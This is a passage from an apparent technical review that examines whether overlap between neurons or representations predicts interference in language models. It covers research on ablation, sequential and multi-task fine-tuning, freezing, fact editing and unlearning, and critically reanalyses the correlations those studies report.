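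Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, describe overlap counts as coarse-grained, because they treat every shared unit as equally entangled. They propose measuring how well a unit's activations separate k concepts. If fᵢ is the distribution of activations for concept i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy in bits, then

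separability = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k].

The result is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. A shared unit can therefore score high if the concepts activate it over different parts of its range.

They also developed a gentler intervention that acts within the same range as NeuronLens and multiplies the activation by 1 − π, where π is the probability that the activation came from the target concept if all concepts are equally common. In the sports and business example, with averages of 10 and 14, an activation of 10 drops almost to zero, while an activation of 12, which is equally likely for both concepts, drops by half.

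In Gemma 2 2B, full ablation raised perplexity by 11 to 24 points, depending on the dataset. Range-based ablation raised it by 0.7 to 2.3, and the probability-based method by less than 0.6. The benefit for other concepts was less consistent. Fereidouni and colleagues measured selectivity as the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average lost on the others. Range-based ablation was clearly more selective than full ablation on only one of five datasets. The probability-based method was more selective on three but less selective on two.

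Across datasets and two models, separability correlated with selectivity at 0.77 for interventions that partly suppress a unit and 0.66 for full ablation. However, these figures combine the models' own units with features from separately trained networks, which were designed to separate concepts and had higher scores. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two kinds of unit. For Gemma's own units, the correlation between separability and the average selectivity of the partial methods is about 0.56, but this is based on only five datasets, which are too few to establish a relationship.

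The main results do not include a matching correlation for overlap, so it is unclear how much better separability is as a predictor. Two of the datasets show that overlap can be a poor guide to how selective an edit will be. In Gemma 2 2B, four parts of speech shared about 38 per cent of their most active units, while 14 encyclopedia topics shared about 9 per cent. Full ablation was more selective for the topics (17 points against 12), as the lower overlap would suggest, but the partial methods were slightly more selective for the parts of speech (an average of 15 points against 12).

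## Sequential training and multi-task training

Unlike ablation, further training can improve a shared neuron, because weight changes that help the new task may also help the old one. A large overlap could therefore predict either damage or transfer, which is improvement on a task the model did not train on.

### Four skills in sequence

Ding and colleagues compared activation-based overlap with the damage later training did to earlier skills. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. They trained it on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing, with 5,120 examples of each. At each stage they kept the checkpoint that did best on the current skill, so the procedure did not protect earlier skills.

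| Test | Original model | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Question answering | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
| Writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |

The mathematics score fell 6.59 points while the model trained on question answering and another 2.24 while it trained on writing. The code score fell about 2 points over the three later stages, and the question answering score did not fall.

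Ding and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the later skills rewrote the neurons that mathematics training had changed. They trained four more models from the original, one per skill, and found the 10 per cent of neurons in each layer whose weights changed most. The Jaccard overlap was up to three and a half times the chance level of 0.053, but it was below 0.19 for every pair of skills, so any two skills changed largely different neurons. In each model, 77 to 89 per cent of the weights changed by less than one ten-millionth.

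The neurons that the skills use overlap much more. Ding and colleagues ranked neurons by mean absolute activation and again kept the top 10 per cent in each layer. Mathematics and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, about ten times chance, so they shared roughly two thirds of their top neurons. Writing overlapped less with the other three skills, at 0.263 to 0.296. Later training can therefore disturb neurons that mathematics uses, even if mathematics training barely changed them.

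Unlike the overlap between active neurons, the overlap between changed neurons is measurable only after training, so it is also no use for forecasting interference.

### What six pairs can establish

The next table compares the overlaps with the measured changes. The third column shows how the earlier skill changed during the stage of sequential training on the later skill. The last two columns show, for models trained on a single skill, the change in the other skill relative to the original model.

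| Earlier and later skill | Overlap of active neurons | Earlier skill, during the later stage | Earlier skill, after training only on the later | Later skill, after training only on the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, question answering | 0.515 | −6.59 | +12.12 | +0.12 |
| Code, mathematics | below 0.515 | −1.98 | +5.08 | +16.44 |
| Code, question answering | below 0.515 | +0.30 | +2.50 | +0.25 |
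| Code, writing | 0.263–0.296 | −0.52 | −1.42 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics, writing | 0.263–0.296 | −2.24 | −3.41 | −1.06 |
| Question answering, writing | 0.263–0.296 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.68 |

Ding and colleagues point out that the pair with the highest overlap also suffered the most damage. With six pairs, this would happen one time in six if overlap and damage were unrelated. The other results in the third column fit this pattern less well. The second-largest loss was in mathematics during training on writing, a pair with low overlap, and code improved slightly during training on question answering. If the overlaps of both code pairs fall between those of the writing pairs and 0.515, the rank correlation of overlap with damage is between 0.03 and 0.54. It would need to be about 0.89 to be significant at the usual threshold.

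Even that test would overstate the evidence, since the six pairs come from only four skills. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the skills had different amounts to lose. Training had raised the mathematics score by 23 points before training on question answering began, while no training raised the question-answering score by more than 3.

The last two columns show a much clearer pattern, with high overlap going with improvement. Among the three skills that overlap more, training on one improved the others in all six cases. In the pairs that include writing, training on one skill made the other worse in all six cases, usually by very little. But all the low overlaps involve writing, so the pattern may amount to a single observation, that writing is unlike the other three skills.

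The pairing of mathematics and question answering had the largest loss in the table and also the second-largest gain. Training the original model on question answering raised the mathematics score by 12.12 points, but the same kind of training after the mathematics stage lowered it by 6.59. From the overlap of 0.515 alone, a researcher could have expected a large effect but could not have predicted whether it would raise or lower the score.

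### Why direction matters

This reversal can occur even with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, its best value is 1 for mathematics and 0.5 for question answering, and each task's loss is the squared distance from its best value. Training on question answering moves the weight to 0.5, which cuts the mathematics loss from 1 to 0.25. But if the model has already trained on mathematics, the weight is at 1, and training on question answering moves it back to 0.5, which raises the mathematics loss from 0 to 0.25.

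The two tasks share the weight equally in both cases. The cases differ only in whether the later update moves the weight towards or away from its best value for mathematics. Once mathematics training has converged, training on another task has almost no room to reduce the mathematics loss by chance, so most changes to the weight can only increase it.

The real scores follow a similar pattern. Training on question answering raised the mathematics score from 43.19 to 55.31 when it came first, and lowered it from 66.49 to 59.90 when it came later. The lowered score was still far above the original model's, which is consistent with the later training having undone part of an earlier gain.

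Ding and colleagues took the neurons that two skills had both changed heavily and computed the cosine between the two sets of weight changes, which is 1 if the changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. For code and mathematics, the average cosine was clearly positive throughout the model. For mathematics and question answering, it was negative in layers 3 to 6 and positive in layers 14 to 21. They conclude that the direction of the changes, not the overlap, distinguishes the helpful pair from the harmful one.

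The principle is sound, but these measurements support it only weakly. Training on question answering raised the original model's mathematics score by 12.12 points, not far short of the 16.44 points from training on code, so the "harmful" pair also transfers strongly. Training on mathematics lowered the code score by 1.98 points even though the directions agreed.

The cosines also compare models that each started from the original, but the damaging update started from the model already trained on mathematics. In the one-weight example, both tasks push the weight upwards from 0, so their cosine is positive, but question answering still does harm when it is trained second. A good forecast would need the direction of the later update, which is unknown until that training has at least begun.

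Averaging over the whole model can also hide whether gradients oppose or align. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on all four skills at once, the whole-model cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero, which suggests no conflict. But the two gradients were consistently opposed in some attention and feed-forward blocks and consistently aligned in others, although the cosines were small even there.

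*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) uses such differences by resolving gradient conflicts separately in each module. Compared with ordinary multi-task reinforcement learning, this raised average scores across mathematics, general chat and instruction following by 4.3 points in a Llama model and 4.5 in a Qwen model. The gain is consistent with conflict being local, but the baseline does not correct for gradient conflicts at all.

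#### The reverse order and a second model

Reversing the order of training changed the result. When mathematics came after question answering, the mathematics score rose from 55.31 to 65.33, and the question-answering score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. Ding and colleagues suggest that the mathematics update barely changes the model in the directions to which question answering is sensitive. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned little from question-answering training, so it had little to forget.

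Training on writing lowered the mathematics score by 3.41 points in the original model and by 2.24 at the end of the full sequence, but raised it by 0.32 straight after training on mathematics alone. No single overlap figure for the two tasks could predict all three changes.

In a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, training on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 40.15 to 48.14 and the question answering score from 38.94 to 47.27. Training on question answering then lowered the mathematics score to 47.56. Ding and colleagues count this as a replication, but the loss of 0.58 points is less than a tenth of the loss in Qwen and could easily be noise in a single run. The transfer from mathematics to question answering was a much larger effect in Phi-4, and it was almost absent in Qwen.

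### Undoing changes to shared neurons

If shared active neurons carry the damage, restoring their old weights should repair some of it. Ding and colleagues tried this on the model that had just trained on question answering. They gave each feed-forward neuron three scores:

- shared activation: its percentile rank for mean activation on mathematics or on question answering, whichever was lower
- size: its percentile rank for how much question-answering training changed its weights
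- conflict: how strongly the weight changes for the two skills opposed each other, or zero if they did not.

They multiplied the three scores, selected 1.3 per cent of the neurons, and reset those neurons' weights to their values from before the question-answering stage, without further training. They also tried each score on its own.

| What they restored | Budget | Mathematics score | Share of the drop recovered | Change in question answering |
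|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Highest shared activation | 1.3% | 61.00 | 16.6% | +0.04 |
| Largest changes | 1.3% | 60.82 | 13.9% | +0.08 |
| Strongest conflict | 1.3% | 60.98 | 16.3% | +0.03 |
| All three scores combined | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Neurons and attention units | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |

Restoring 1.3 per cent of the neurons, chosen only because they were active on both skills, recovered about a sixth of the lost accuracy without harming question answering. Restoring random neurons recovered none of it. This is some of the best evidence that activation-based overlap is related to interference.

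The experiment can't show which score is best. The gains over the damaged model range from about 0.6 to 1.35 points, and restoring random neurons made performance 0.41 points worse, which gives an idea of the noise. Some of the results are also hard to explain except as noise. Combining shared activation with size recovered 9.6 per cent of the drop, less than either score recovered alone. Conflict did no better than shared activation, so the experiment does not confirm that direction is the more informative of the two.

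The division of the neuron budget among layers may also matter. When Ding and colleagues ranked neurons by shared activation but used the combined score to set the number per layer, recovery rose from 16.6 to 20.4 per cent, matching the full method. Including the conflict score concentrates the selected neurons in early and late layers.

The largest recovery was 57.4 per cent of the drop, using a budget of 9.8 per cent that included parts of the attention layers. Restoring only feed-forward neurons recovered less at a similar budget. Much of the damage therefore lies in weights that comparisons of neuron sets do not cover.

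More training repaired the damage better than restoring weights did. After all four stages, another 135 steps on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. Most of the improvement came early, and scores on the other three skills changed by less than 0.6 points. Ding and colleagues call this a short refresh, though the original mathematics stage took only 180 steps.

### Overlap as a sign of transfer

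Training on all the tasks together avoids the problem of task order but not interference. Ding and colleagues' jointly trained model scored 48.61 on code, 64.80 on mathematics and 62.11 on question answering. The models specialised in each skill scored 4.06, 2.04 and 1.20 points higher, respectively. Writing was the only skill that lost nothing from joint training, and its active neurons overlap least with those of the other skills.

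Leng and Xiong found a similar drawback when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on three tasks at once. They used gradient attribution to choose which neurons to train, varying the share from 10 to 100 per cent. They trained one group of models on classification tasks, such as judging product reviews, and another on generation tasks, such as summarising news. They tested each model on its own three tasks and on six others.

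As Leng and Xiong trained more neurons, performance on the trained tasks peaked at 70 per cent of neurons for classification and 50 per cent for generation, then fell. They attribute the fall to interference among the three tasks, because it did not occur when they trained a separate model for each task. Performance on other tasks of the same type kept rising as they trained more neurons.

| Trained and tested on | Overlap at 10% of neurons | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | Transfer to new tasks |
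|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, classification | 20.8% | 53.9% | 84.5% | 96.2% | Yes |
| Generation, generation | 21.6% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 94.3% | Yes |
| Generation, classification | 11.8% | 40.2% | 69.3% | 81.8% | Yes |
| Classification, generation | 12.9% | 41.6% | 71.5% | 83.5% | No |

Leng and Xiong conclude that greater overlap goes with better generalisation to tasks outside the training set. Overlap was also greatest where the trained tasks had begun to interfere, so in one experiment it rose as results improved on new tasks and worsened on the trained ones.

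However, much of this pattern arises because larger sets of neurons overlap more by chance. Training more neurons increases the overlap whatever the tasks are, and may improve transfer simply because more of the model can learn.

Each percentage also measures the overlap between two pools of neurons, each combining the sets for three tasks. Three unrelated sets of 10 per cent would together cover about 27 per cent of the neurons, and two random pools of that size would have a Jaccard overlap of 16 per cent. Three identical sets would cover 10 per cent, giving a chance overlap of 5 per cent. The chance level therefore lies between 5 and 16 per cent, so the 12 to 13 per cent overlap between classification and generation may be no more than chance. The 21 to 22 per cent overlap within each type is above chance.

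A fairer test holds the number of neurons constant and compares different tasks. At 10 per cent of neurons, overlap was higher within each task type than between types, and transfer did occur within types. But training on generation also helped classification, while training on classification did not help generation, even though the overlap was nearly the same. Leng and Xiong suggest that generation is harder because the model must write connected text rather than just a label. They acknowledge that overlap does not guarantee transfer.

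For each of six test tasks, they also took six models, each fully fine-tuned on a different task, and measured how similar the weights of the training task's neurons were to those of the test task's neurons. This similarity correlated with the models' performance on the test task at 0.79 to 0.97, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.83. These figures are imprecise because each correlation uses only six models, and the similarity can be measured only after training. Like Ding and colleagues' cosines, it adds information about what the shared or related neurons do, which a count of them doesn't provide.

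#### Training only one task's neurons

Leng and Xiong then used their neuron sets to reduce forgetting. For each new task in a sequence, their method trains only that task's neurons. A second version also weights the neurons of earlier tasks at inference by how similar those tasks are to the current one. They compared both versions with ordinary fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights.

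| Method | Average accuracy after four tasks | After eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| LoRA | 53.8 | 47.7 |
| Only the current task's neurons | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| The same, weighted by task similarity | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| A separate model for each task | 77.2 | 84.5 |

The improvement is large and held for all three task orders on each benchmark, but it is unclear how much of it comes from choosing the right neurons. Changing a small part of a model usually causes less forgetting than changing all of it, and the comparison does not include a model in which the same number of random neurons were trained on the tasks in sequence. In the earlier single-task experiments, models learned very little when only random neurons were trained, so such a model might also have forgotten little.

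The method also leaves shared neurons trainable. If a neuron belongs to both the second and the fifth task, training on the fifth can overwrite the weights learned for the second. This may be one reason the gap between this method and separate models widens from about 4 points with four tasks to 12.5 with eight.

### Neurons that most tasks activate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* that tasks share too many neurons for isolation to work. They ran Llama3-3B and Qwen3-4B on 15 instruction-following tasks and counted a neuron as activated if the magnitude of its average activation exceeded a small threshold. Most neurons activated by one task were also activated by others, and some by all 15. A gradient-based measure of individual weights showed similar overlap.

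The first part of this finding is less informative than it seems. If each task activated a random 10 per cent of the neurons, a neuron from one task's set would have a 77 per cent chance of being in at least one of the other 14 sets. The neurons common to all 15 tasks are much more informative, because independent sets of this size would have essentially none in common. They resemble the core that all seven tasks shared in the study of legal reasoning, where leaving out a few hundred units prevented a general collapse in some models.

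Wang and colleagues infer that the shared neurons receive conflicting gradients from different tasks. Their overlap measurements do not test this, because a neuron can be active on 15 tasks and still receive gradients that agree across all 15. They also noticed that certain neurons were consistently active together, and they interpret these groups as basic abilities that many tasks use. On that view, a model that reuses its skills well would be expected to share many neurons across tasks.

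Their training method therefore separates groups of weights instead of tasks. It splits each weight matrix into parts that start out at right angles, and regroups them during training to keep their gradients at right angles too. Averaged over six models, it scored 2.68 points higher than the best earlier method on ROUGE, which measures how closely a text matches a reference.

### Protecting the most active units

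If an old task depends on its most active units, freezing those units during later training should limit the damage to that task. AWARe, by Liao and colleagues, is the most direct test of this with an activation-based score, although it scores output channels outside the feed-forward blocks rather than feed-forward neurons. It freezes the highest-scoring 30 per cent of these channels and trains the rest, while keeping all the feed-forward blocks frozen.

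Liao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, either on IconQA, which asks questions about diagrams, or on writing captions. They measured how much of its original performance it kept on four older tests of visual question answering. With AWARe, it kept 98.4 per cent after IconQA and 94.2 per cent after captions. With the best competing methods, it kept 91.8 and 89.9 per cent, and with ordinary LoRA, 73.3 and 81.6 per cent. The model also learned both new tasks slightly better with AWARe than with any competitor.

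To test the score, the researchers used other methods to choose which 30 per cent of the channels to freeze. The original model averaged 61.09 on the four older tests.

| How they chose the frozen channels | Older tests after IconQA | Older tests after captions | IconQA | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.94 | 49.46 | 86.32 | 116.31 |
| Largest weights | 58.51 | 53.52 | 85.51 | 115.19 |
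| 30% weight size, 70% activation | 58.69 | 53.90 | 84.66 | 115.24 |
| Activation | 60.13 | 57.56 | 86.92 | 120.94 |

After training on IconQA, the older tests fell by 1 point when the most active channels were frozen, compared with about 11 points when random channels were frozen. Choosing what to freeze by weight size, which requires no calibration text, gave most of the same protection, with a fall of 2.6 points. Activation had a clearer advantage after training on captions, where the older tests fell by 3.5 points instead of 7.6. The comparison does not include a gradient score applied in the same way.

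Very few channels may be responsible. When only the most active 1 per cent were frozen, the average score on the older tests after training on IconQA was 58.4, well above the average when a random 30 per cent were frozen. Freezing 90 per cent preserved nearly all of the performance on the older tests but cut the IconQA score from 86.92 to 54.62.

#### General units or task units?

AWARe's results depend little on the calibration text. When Liao and colleagues calibrated on one older test at a time, the model kept 95.1 to 96.5 per cent of its performance on all four. Calibrating on a given test did not always preserve performance on that test best. Scores on OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, were slightly higher when the channels came from either of two other tests. Calibrating on MMMU, a general exam-style benchmark, preserved performance on the older tests almost as well as calibrating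 on samples of those tests, and the model retained 97.4 per cent after training on IconQA.

The most active channels are therefore mostly the same for all these tasks, much like the neurons that Wang and colleagues found active on all 15 of their tasks. Protecting these channels helps every older task. But the score is a poor guide to which older task a particular change will damage, because every older task would overlap heavily with the new one.

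Earlier tasks were less fully protected in a longer sequence. Liao and colleagues trained the model on remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance in turn, recalibrating before each stage with samples from every earlier task. The medicine score still fell from 59.44 to 47.01, with 9.19 points of that drop occurring during finance training, while the remote sensing score ended where it began. The final average of 62.10 was the highest among the nine methods they compared, but two of the others resulted in less forgetting.

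Freezing a channel's weights does not fix its output, because changes in earlier layers alter its input. Freezing worked least well in the feed-forward layers, where the neurons are. When Liao and colleagues trained those layers as well, performance on the older tasks fell below 30 points, even though AWARe was still freezing the most active units.

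## Fact editing and unlearning: location and other predictors of damage

Freezing protects old knowledge by keeping updates away from the units it depends on, whereas fact editing finds where a model stores a fact, such as the country Paris is in, and changes the weights there. Unlearning does something similar to remove facts or topics. In both cases, knowing the location might make the change more successful or help predict damage to other knowledge. Success and damage need separate tests, because a change can succeed on its target and still damage other knowledge.

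### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between location and editing on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that it knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, which needs only forward passes. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model became much less likely to give the right answer. They then copied the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers into the noisy run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores:

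tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy),

where each term is the probability of the right answer. In one example, the model named Seattle as the city of the Space Needle with probability 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring five layers raised this to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.54.

Next, they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the output weights of a single feed-forward layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At the layer that ROME normally edits in GPT-J, edits tended to be slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

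ROME's average success rate was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

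These figures concern success on the target. To measure damage, Hase and colleagues checked whether edits also changed the answers for similar subjects. After an edit that moves Paris to another country, for example, the model should still place Marseille in France. Tracing added at most 2 percentage points to the explained variance in this damage. The layer largely determined whether an edit worked, but it was also a poor predictor of damage. It explained 30 per cent of the variance in damage for one combination of method and goal, and about 5 per cent or less for the other 19.

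This result means that a plausible method of finding a fact can fail to show where to change it. It doesn't rule out a useful neuron score, because causal tracing locates groups of layers rather than neurons.

### Testing against a known location

A localisation method is hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing one method with another only shows whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored before training the model on them.

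They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. They then tested whether the unlearning methods could remove details about three of the groups and keep those about the other three.

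Boglioni and colleagues measured how well each method's changes picked out the right weights. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a random weight from the groups to be forgotten ranks as more changed than a random weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect localisation. They tried several ways of ranking the changes and reported the best result for each method.

Three existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516, which is practically chance. SimNPO trains against the unwanted answers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to update, and AlphaEdit edits a fixed range of feed-forward layers in a way meant to protect other knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues also built an "oracle" that is given the right weights and can change only those, and it scored about 0.91.

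The table gives the results for email addresses. The middle columns show the percentage of answer tokens that the model still got right, and the last column shows the change in its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in percentage points.

| Model and method | AUC | Answers to forget | Answers to keep | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
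| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100 | −1.8 |
| 1B, oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100 | −28.8 |
| 7B, oracle | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 |

All three existing methods were equally poor at finding the location, but the damage they did differed greatly. AlphaEdit harmed the answers it should have kept but not general knowledge. In the larger model, SimNPO harmed general knowledge but not the answers it should have kept. MemFlex appears to have done little harm, but it left the probability of the answers it should have kept below 2 per cent in both models, compared with 99.9 per cent for the oracle. Poor localisation therefore doesn't determine how much damage a method does or what it damages.

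The oracle combined strong forgetting with little damage, which suggests that editing the right location helps. Some of its advantage could also come from making a smaller edit, since it changed at most 15 per cent of the eligible weights. The comparison doesn't include a control that applies the same training procedure to a random 15 per cent.

This experiment also poses a problem for any forecast based on whole neurons. The six groups' weights are scattered at random, so practically every neuron holds some weights from every group, and the groups overlap almost completely when counted by neurons. Yet the oracle could remove three groups and keep the others. Real models may not store facts in this way, but the result shows that two sets of facts can share neurons and still be separable. Boglioni and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Chang and colleagues, who found that neurons chosen by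 attribution were largely the same for different memorised texts.

### Similarity between gradients

If learning two facts would change the weights in similar directions, changing one fact should also change the other. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this similarity with GradSim, the cosine between the gradients of the two facts' answer probabilities. GradSim needs a backward pass for each fact and uses the weights directly, without selecting neurons.

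They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B using ROME and a related method, MEMIT. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, for example, the model should also give the Syrian pound as his country's currency. GradSim's correlation with how well edits spread to such related facts reached 0.85. The data form two clusters, probably of successful and unsuccessful edits, so much of this correlation may reflect the difference between the clusters.

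This kind of spread is desirable, however, while a forecast of damage concerns facts that should stay the same. For those facts, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the right answer's probability. They take this as confirmation that GradSim is specific to intended spread, but it is a negative result for forecasting interference.

Edits can still cause unwanted changes when gradient similarity is high. After the same edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, so the edit affected both, even though the two should have opposite answers.

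### Similarity between subjects

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) have better evidence on actual damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They studied how learning new facts makes a model forget old ones, mainly in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They trained the model to assign each of a set of invented places to a real country. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

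The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on old facts that were not in the training data fell by 39 percentage points from its peak with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points with identifiers, regardless of the number of new facts. This suggests that limited storage space alone doesn't explain the forgetting, since it should have led to similar harm from both kinds of place.

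To test intermediate cases, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with parts of an identifier. Before training, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's final-layer representations of the new places and those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| New places | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop on old facts (points) |
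|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Ranking the four groups by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by forgetting, and similarity can be measured with forward passes alone. With four groups, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. The groups also differ in how natural their names look, which could affect forgetting for other reasons. The comparison predicts the average damage from a batch of new facts, not which city the model will forget.

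#### Why similarity should matter

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject, called its key, to an answer. A small training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old subject by

change = learning rate · answer term · (k_new · k_old),

where the answer term depends on the two facts' answers, and the product of the keys determines which old facts the step affects. For many new facts, they add up the squares of these products to get a total overlap S. Forgetting an old fact then becomes less likely as the ratio

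m / (η √(S/d))

increases, where m is the lead of the right answer over the next best one, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in a key. The theory assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, and it predicts the order of the groups but not the size of the drops.

A similar calculation shows what a count of shared neurons leaves out. A gradient step on a new fact changes each neuron's output vector in proportion to that neuron's activation on the new fact. Its effect on an old fact is then proportional to

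Σ aᵢ(new) · aᵢ(old),

which sums over all the neurons in the layer, not just the top ones. Suppose four neurons have activations of 3, 2, 2 and 0 on the new fact and 0, 2, 2 and 3 on the old one. If a researcher keeps only the top neuron for each fact, the sets do not overlap. But the sum is 8 and the cosine is 0.47, so training on the new fact would still disturb the old one. Counting shared neurons is a rough version of this sum, with each activation replaced by 1 or 0.

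### Neighbourhoods of facts

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three predictors on the same edits. They edited GPT-J with five methods and checked the neighbouring facts that each edit should have left unchanged. On average, 54 to 71 per cent of these facts went from right to wrong, depending on the method.

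They computed three measures before editing:

- key proximity: the average cosine between the edited fact's key and the keys of its neighbours
- gradient similarity: the average cosine between the facts' gradients, much like GradSim
- density: how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved cluster together, calculated as 1 divided by their average squared distance from their mean.

Huang and colleagues divided the edits into three equal groups for each measure and compared the damage. Damage rose with key proximity and, most clearly, with density. Gradient similarity was only weakly related to damage, but it was associated with better spread to facts that should change, as Qin and colleagues had also found. Huang and colleagues describe these as correlations and report group averages, not coefficients, so it is hard to say how accurately any of the measures would predict the damage from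 a single edit.

Of these predictors, key proximity is the most similar to activation-based neuron overlap. Editors like ROME change a layer's output weights, so the key is the list of the layer's neuron activations for the fact. Key proximity therefore compares the same numbers that an activation score would use, but without a cutoff.

Density, by contrast, involves no comparison with the edited fact. Some of the facts to be preserved are about the edited subject, and facts about the same subject may have nearly identical keys, so high density could partly mean that many of the neighbours share a subject.

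Huang and colleagues also built an editing method that restricts how much it changes facts whose keys lie close to those of preserved facts. In Llama 3 8B, removing this restriction lowered two measures of preservation by 16.3 and 19.2 points. However, the restriction also penalises large changes in general, so removing it does not isolate the effect of proximity.

### Closeness to the forgotten examples

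Closeness seems to matter in unlearning too. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned image classifiers with models retrained from scratch without the deleted images. This comparison excludes changes that leaving those images out of training would also cause, which are not really damage.

When they deleted the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits most similar to 9 in the model's internal representation lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. The pattern held for two unlearning methods, one that raises the loss on the deleted images and one that gives them random labels. For a simple linear model that unlearns a single example f by raising its loss, Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected extra loss on a retained example q is approximately

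c · (x_q · x_f)²,

where x_q and x_f are the two examples' features and c is the same for every retained example. Because of the square, an example that points in the opposite direction suffers as much as one that points the same way.

Training on the retained examples during unlearning can repair the damage to those examples, but in one theoretical analysis it leaves errors on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. A developer who tested only the examples used for the repair would miss those errors.

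Their experiments did not include language models. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, report that damage from unlearning is also local in language models. Their method trains more often on retained examples that are especially vulnerable to this damage.

#### The same closeness with less damage

Closeness can indicate where damage will occur, but the amount depends heavily on how the model is changed. Kaplan and colleagues also trained a model on 8,000 real facts it did not know and 8,000 it did. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier copy's predictions, reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts. The overlap before training was the same in both cases.

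A penalty for moving the weights away from their earlier values did not work as well. With 10,000 name-like places, forgetting stayed near 10 points, about the same as with ordinary training, unless the penalty was strong enough to prevent learning.

Dolgova and Stich likewise reduced the damage near the deleted images by replacing random labels with the predictions of a small network trained on similar retained images. The choice of unlearning method can even reverse a relationship. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how closely facts were connected in a body of text. Better-connected facts were more likely to survive one unlearning method and less likely to survive another. This result concerns the facts targeted for unlearning, not damage to the rest.

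### Changing entanglement in the model itself

Most of these studies compared different facts or examples in the same model. Facts that lie close together may differ from isolated facts in other ways, such as how common they are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead changed the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same. The paper uses "entanglement" to mean that two kinds of knowledge share representations, processing or parameters inside a network.

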